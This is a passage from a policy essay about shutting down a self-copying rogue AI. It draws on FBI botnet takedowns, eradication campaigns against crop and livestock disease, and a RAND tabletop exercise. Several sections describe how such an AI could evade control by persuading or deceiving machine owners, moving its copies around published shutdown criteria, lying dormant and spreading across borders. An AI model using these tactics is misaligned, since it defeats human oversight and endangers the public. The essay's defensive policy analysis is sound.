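The burden on outsiders would then come earlier and take a different form. Barnett writes that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running it, which could include those of universities and small firms. Barnett and colleagues also list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs as a possible measure, though they hope consumer computers would be exempt. They say the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer machines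 has not even reached the prototype stage.

Officials who tracked chips would still miss stored copies. The Qwen weights in the largest test took up about 119 gigabytes, which many laptops could store even though they couldn't run the model. Switching off every suitable GPU would stop the AI from running, but any laptop with a stored copy could supply a new one when the GPUs came back on.

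## Whether owners of clean machines would resist

No government has yet ordered people to give up working computers because an AI might be on them, so any forecast of their reaction is an extrapolation. Part of the evidence is how owners of trees and livestock have reacted to eradication campaigns. A closer precedent is the American practice, since 2011, of officials disabling malware on private computers without first getting the owners' consent.

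### Removing malware without asking

In the first and gentlest operation, the Justice Department took over the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood and used them to command each infected computer to stop running the malware temporarily. Owners could opt out (Iftimie, 2021, *No Server Left Behind*). Internet providers also warned their customers and gave them cleaning tools. The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000 (Edgar, 2024, *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*).

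Edgar, a former national security privacy official, thinks the machines that were still infected showed the limits of voluntary measures. Those limits would matter much more with an AI that copies itself, because it could soon spread from those machines back to the rest.

Later operations relied on search warrants. Since a 2016 change to Rule 41, the federal rule on warrants, one judge can authorise remote searches of computers across the country if malware has damaged them. In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to remove small programs that hackers had left on email servers running Microsoft Exchange so that they could get back in. Agents sent a command through each program that made the server delete the program. The warrant barred them from copying anything else or changing how the servers worked. Iftimie, a former Justice Department official, explains that many of the owners were small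 or medium-sized firms and that the FBI probably had no reliable way to reach them all quickly.

In the operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, four almost identical warrants covered any router in the United States infected with the group's malware. The FBI could wait up to 60 days before telling owners, so that the hackers would not find out and interfere. That worry was reasonable. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that the hackers in another case, which involved a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, tried to stop the FBI and failed.

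Officials have since become more careful about side effects. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested its commands on the affected models before resetting routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked, and owners could undo the changes with the reset button. The department also reports that the FBI tested the commands it used to delete PlugX, malware used by Chinese-backed hackers, and that the work took nine warrants. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes the latest case, which concerned malware that had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and helped criminals extort money from at least 44 American victims.

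| Operation | Machines officials reached | What they did | How owners found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Most of almost 800,000 infected US computers | Paused the malware; providers offered cleaning tools | From providers, with a right to opt out |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Several hundred servers | Deleted the hackers' access programs | Afterwards |
| Volt Typhoon, announced January 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Made the malware delete itself | Up to 60 days later |
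| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Deleted the malware | Afterwards, through providers |
| Russian router network, 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Reset settings and blocked the hackers' way in | Through providers |
| Gootloader, 2026 | Over 100 servers | Removed the malware and seized web addresses | Through providers and security response teams |

The published objections come mainly from lawyers and technology writers. Schwarz, in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, argues that Rule 41 exists for gathering evidence, not for cleaning computers. He points out that anyone else who deleted code from other people's machines without permission would be committing a crime. Twenty-two senators raised concerns in 2016 about using the rule this way. Law professor Scott Shackelford told CyberScoop that the FBI could now hack into computers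 "at will". Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) criticizes a five-page warrant for covering every computer the FBI sent its software to in one operation, and quotes an unnamed source who said victims would never learn of it.

On the other side, a commentator in The Washington Times (2019) notes that a warrant requires evidence of a crime, but the place searched need not belong to a criminal. Iftimie thinks the 2021 operation was justified because the threat was urgent, the FBI touched only the malicious files, and a judge had reviewed the plan.

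Florida's courts struck down warrants covering gardens across a whole county, and the legislature then required officials to list each address. The Volt Typhoon warrants, by contrast, covered the entire country and listed no addresses, although they limited agents to a particular piece of code. Edgar doubts that one judge's finding of probable cause protects owners enough when officials can use the same reasoning to delete any code they call illegal.

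Few owners had a reason to take that argument to court, because their routers and servers kept working and the FBI had removed only a criminal's software. This is good evidence that people tolerate a brief, free and nearly invisible intrusion into an infected machine, but weak evidence about clean machines, since officials did not set out to disable any clean machines in these operations.

The warrants would not obviously cover clean machines either. The 2016 change applies to computers that someone has damaged without permission, and the FBI seizes the malicious code on them. A clean machine has no such damage and no malicious code to seize. Officials would be in roughly the position of Florida's agriculture department before 2002, when it was felling trees that stood near infected ones although the law covered only trees that harboured canker.

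### Resistance would come late

Judges who halted a felling or a cull did so partly because nobody can restore a tree or an ostrich. The owner of a wiped computer can usually have it running again within a day if there is a backup, and a few hours without a laptop would seldom count as harm that money cannot repair. Courts would therefore probably refuse to delay a quick cleaning unless it threatened irreplaceable data or equipment that keeps patients alive. No court has ruled on such a case, so this is an inference from the rulings on trees and birds.

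Owners could do little to delay the first shutdown if officials acted through internet providers and cloud companies. A Florida householder could lock the gate and a British farmer could turn the slaughter team away, but a provider can disconnect thousands of customers without visiting any of them. Machines that can run offline would be harder to shut down, because someone would have to find them.

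The greater danger is that owners would switch machines back on too soon. Suppose officials have disconnected a million machines, of which a thousand hold a copy, so the chance q that any given machine is a host is one in a thousand. They want everything to stay off for another T = 10 days. Reconnecting is worth d = $50 a day to the owner. If the machine does hold a copy, reconnecting costs the owner h = $1,500 and costs other people H = $1 million. An owner who counts only personal losses reconnects when

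d × T > q × h

The owner gains $500 by reconnecting and has an expected loss of $1.50, so the owner reconnects. For everyone together, reconnecting is worthwhile only when the gain, d × T, exceeds the total expected loss, q × (h + H), which is about $1,000. Nearly all the machines would cause no trouble, so each owner could truthfully say that theirs was probably clean. Florida's homeowners could say the same of their trees in counties where few of the felled trees were infected.

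These figures are invented, but the gap between the two sums exists whenever most of the harm falls on others. The gap also becomes harder for officials to deal with over time. Florida had to fell each tree only once, and then had only to enforce a ban on replanting. A shutdown needs everyone's co-operation every day, and an owner can end it by plugging in a cable. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI might stay quiet, which would make it very tempting to restore the network. Farmers in 2001 could see the number of cases falling, but after a few quiet weeks, owners of machines would be unable to tell whether the AI was dead or dormant.

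Britain could safely relax its cull because the epidemic was already shrinking. Relaxing a shutdown in the same way could undo it if even a few surviving copies of the AI could again spread as fast as before.

### Who would count as a neighbour

Anyone in Florida could measure 1,900 feet on a map, but a shared software flaw, password or network is much harder to see. Many owners do not know which software their machines run, so they could hardly check whether an order was correct.

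A definition based on a flaw often lets owners escape it by installing a patch, whereas Florida's homeowners could not move a mature grapefruit tree out of the circle. If officials announced that patched machines could stay online, many owners would patch instead of resisting. The British rule that spared cattle on farms with adequate precautions followed the same principle.

But patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. On the Exchange servers, the hackers' programs kept working after owners had patched the original flaw. The FBI's cleanup removed the programs but left the flaw open to the next attacker. Before exempting a machine, officials would need proof that it had been both patched and cleaned. Nobody has a system for supplying that proof for most household computers.

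Publishing the definition would also create a problem, because a capable AI could read the criteria and move its copies to machines that don't meet them. Florida could announce its radius without this risk because the bacteria could not respond to the announcement.

### Disputed danger and a persuasive opponent

British farmers had seen foot-and-mouth disease or knew people who had, and few doubted that it existed. A rogue AI could be far more dangerous than any livestock disease, but when officials ordered the shutdown, the danger might still be a forecast that experts disagreed about. Most owners who believed the worst forecasts would presumably comply to protect themselves. Those who thought officials had mistaken an ordinary software failure for a rogue AI would have the same grievance as the people at the ostrich farm, who saw healthy birds and were only told that they were dangerous.

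An AI might also try to persuade owners to resist. Gruetzemacher lists persuasion and deception among the methods a contained AI could use against the people trying to neutralise it, and it could use them on owners too. It could offer to pay for the use of a machine, do useful work for the owner, or spread false accounts of what officials were doing. In the Coreflood operation, the right to keep the malware was a formality because hardly anyone would want it, but some people might well want to keep a capable AI.

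No disease has ever persuaded people to defend it, so the biological cases offer little guidance on a rogue AI that could. The ostrich farm does show that a cause can attract supporters who have no stake in it, even when the pathogen can't persuade anyone. Persuasive AI would also harm honest objectors, because officials could dismiss a real complaint as the AI's propaganda. Owners wrongly accused of being fooled by the AI would then have even less reason to co-operate.

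### Machines in other countries

Florida and Britain could each decide what happened inside their own borders. The FBI's warrants also apply only within the United States. According to the Justice Department, the warrant used to disable the Snake malware in 2023 authorised remote access to computers in the United States. In the Volt Typhoon case, Edgar notes that the FBI cleaned only American routers although the botnet was worldwide. The Gootloader operation involved several countries, but it targeted criminals whom most governments are happy to see stopped.

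Gruetzemacher writes that no single country could manage an AI embedded in many countries without either cooperating with the others or violating their sovereignty. If some governments refused to cooperate, copies would keep arriving from abroad, much as wild birds keep bringing avian influenza back to poultry farms. Owners who might accept a month offline to remove an AI for good would have much less reason to do so if it was going to return. This too is an inference, but the poultry industry's growing interest in vaccines suggests that producers lose patience with repeated culling.

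### What officials chose in RAND's exercise

Smith and colleagues ran their rogue-AI exercise four times in 2025, with about 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and public utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

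All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the attackers reached it, which amounts to pre-emptive culling. They preferred targeted shutdowns to general ones, but doubted that the government could carry them out. It had no list of which systems to unplug first and no established way to work with the companies that made or ran them, some of which were abroad. Participants also asked for estimates of the economic harm their emergency measures would do, but nobody had any.

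When the groups could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Their choice also depended on whom they blamed. All four groups thought that stopping a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, but they would have wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, and they could not do both. They identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Bystanders' losses would be easiest to justify for such steps, which would still serve a purpose if the groups had blamed the wrong culprit.

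Participants discussed owners' rights less. When asked what the government should have done earlier, two groups discussed building shutdown switches into products and worried about security and civil rights. Two groups also discussed how the public might react. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis, and neither group reached agreement. None of the earlier campaigns had to plan for people destroying too much. In Miami, for example, residents did not cut down their neighbours' trees out of fear of canker.

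The exercise lasted two hours, and all the participants played the president's senior advisers. It is useful evidence of what leaders may want to order, but it cannot show whether people would obey, because nobody played an owner, a judge or the head of a cloud company.

Florida's experience suggests that leaders could easily lose the support of cloud companies and their largest customers. Citrus growers there backed canker eradication for a decade, then abandoned it when it threatened about a quarter of their groves. Cloud companies and their customers might similarly support closing one infected data centre but oppose closing a whole region, because the shutdown would then cost them more than they expected the AI to. Growers could compare the two costs using years of experience with canker. Nobody could do so with confidence for a rogue AI, so the businesses might withdraw their support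 too early or, if they were frightened enough, not at all.

### Living with rogue AI

Endemic management of rogue AI would mean accepting that some copies will always exist and spending money every year to keep them few and weak. The work would probably resemble current efforts against malware, with faster patching, checks on who rents powerful servers, and regular operations to remove the copies investigators find. Machine owners would pay much of the cost, as Florida's growers paid for copper sprays once the state stopped felling trees.

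People already live with malware that keeps coming back. Edgar expects that Volt Typhoon or another group will build a new botnet or change its methods, and a remnant of infected machines can let an old botnet re-form. Few people would support switching off the internet to prevent this. Someone who thinks small populations of rogue AI are tolerable can argue that most copies would be short of computing power and money, and that they would do less harm than an attempt to remove them all. Gruetzemacher's scheme has a category for AIs that resist shutdown but lack the ability or access to pose a serious problem. He also accepts that an AI may survive during containment as long as it cannot operate freely, and that recovery can begin before it is eliminated.

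Whether a population stays small depends on a few rates. Let N be the number of running copies, a the number of new escapes per day, b the number of new copies each existing one makes per day, and m the fraction that defenders remove per day. Then

dN/dt = a + (b − m) × N

Suppose a copies escape each day, each running copy makes b new copies a day, and defenders remove a fraction m of all copies a day. If m is greater than b, the population settles at a/(m − b). If defenders remove 7 per cent of copies a day, half are gone within ten days, the typical time organisations take to detect an intruder. With one escape a day, about 20 copies would be running at any time if b is 0.02, and 100 if b is 0.06. Once b passes 0.07, the population grows until it runs out of machines.

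At current detection speeds, a rogue AI is tolerable in this model only if each copy makes fewer than one new copy every two weeks. In the four-server test, each copy made another in under an hour, but outside the laboratory suitable targets may be so scarce that the copying rate, b, is close to zero. Nobody has measured b outside the laboratory, and measuring how often AI agents can copy themselves onto well-defended machines would do more to settle the question than further argument.

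The opposing view is that b will not stay constant. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone use Florida's Burmese pythons as a warning. They cite biologists who think the population probably began with a small number of pet snakes released in the Everglades before 1985. Raccoon and opossum numbers there have since fallen by 99 per cent, according to another study they cite. Florida now pays hunters to catch the snakes and runs an annual competition, but Stone and Stone, who are lawyers, admit that this is a losing battle. The state's endemic management of pythons began after the period when removing a few dozen might have been enough.

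The comparison has limits. Stone and Stone write about robots and other physical objects that keep operating after their owners abandon them, and a delivery robot cannot copy itself. Pythons also spread across a wilderness where almost nothing hunted them, whereas companies guard their servers. But an AI could adapt faster than a snake. The dormant AI that Gruetzemacher imagines would restart with what it had learned from its first failure. A surviving agent might also install a newer and more capable model than itself, since the hacking tests showed that an agent need not copy its own weights. A small population of weak copies could therefore become more dangerous without growing in number.

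Defenders would improve too, and some participants in each run of RAND's exercise thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI. If they are right, a very broad shutdown could backfire by switching off the defenders' systems along with the rogue's and lowering m when it mattered most.

For citrus growers, the worst outcome of being wrong about canker was losing a crop, but if tolerating a few rogue copies goes wrong, there may be no second chance to eradicate them. This is the best reason for trying hard to remove an AI while it is confined to a few known machines, when few bystanders would lose anything. Once it has spread to household computers in many countries, eradication may no longer be possible without doing more harm than people would accept. Many RAND participants thought an effective response to the outbreak in their scenario might be almost impossible, so a government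 could end up managing a rogue AI as endemic without having chosen to.

### Settling the terms in advance

Governments could reduce resistance by deciding before an emergency who may order a shutdown and what owners are owed. Edgar proposes a dedicated law for removing malware where voluntary measures have failed. Officials could act only on devices hijacked from innocent owners, and could not interfere with the devices' legitimate functions or copy other data. Judges could seek independent technical advice, and officials would have to report back on mistakes. Independent advice would have helped Florida's homeowners when they disputed the science behind the radius.

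His law would not authorise a shutdown of clean machines, though, because a shutdown interferes with everything the machine does. A law for rogue AI would need to define which machines count as exposed, limit how long officials can keep one off without justifying it, and give owners a quick way to show that their machine is clean. Stone and Stone would have an agency decide which AI-driven objects people may destroy, possibly with review by a judge, because a legislature would be too slow to judge each new type.

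The earlier cases suggest that such a law would help but would not be enough. Canada had a clear law and still took ten months to kill one flock. If an AI could copy itself in an hour, judges would have to hear challenges only after the shutdown. Owners would be more likely to accept this if the law guaranteed a hearing within days.

Money set aside in advance would make the guarantee more believable. In the earlier example of an imperfect test, officials disabled 9,990 clean machines. If each owner lost $50 a day for ten days and then paid $200 for cleaning, full compensation would come to about $7 million, so prepaying is practical for targeted measures like this one. Compensation at the same rate for disconnecting all one million vulnerable machines would cost roughly $700 million, which a government could still pay. Prepaid compensation would be mostly symbolic for a measure as drastic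 as closing a major cloud region, because the losses would spread to customers of customers and no fund could cover them.

Stone and Stone suggest a possible source for the money, a licence fee for each risky robot based on how hard it would be to find and destroy. The fee would be held in escrow for whoever eventually captured the robot, though an owner who disposed of it properly could get some or all of the fee back. A government could extend the idea by making AI developers pay into a fund for bystanders. That would put the cost on the people who profit from the risk, which Florida never did with its growers. The fund would work poorly for openly available models, since anyone can copy the weights without paying a fee.

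Paying owners in full could also encourage them to neglect security, as it can encourage poultry farmers to neglect disease prevention. Paying only owners who had installed security updates within a reasonable time would prevent much of this neglect, but it would be harsh on people whose manufacturers had stopped issuing updates. Most of the routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked no longer received updates.

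The emergency supplies that Gruetzemacher recommends would also help, because people with food, medicine and a working telephone can wait longer before demanding their machines back. He discusses how the supplies would affect leaders and how visible preparation might deter an AI from trying to seize control, but not how the supplies would affect owners.

Rehearsals could test whether owners would resist, and Scotland's rehearsed plans seem to have helped in 2001. RAND has rehearsed the decision with a few dozen officials and analysts. A more useful trial would involve owners, for example by switching off one cloud region at an announced time and recording which hospitals and shops stopped working. This would cost money and annoy people, and an announced test is easier than a real emergency. It would also give an AI information about the plan. Governments could limit that risk by showing the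 criteria for choosing machines only to a judge with technical advisers, while publishing how long a shutdown may last and what owners will receive.
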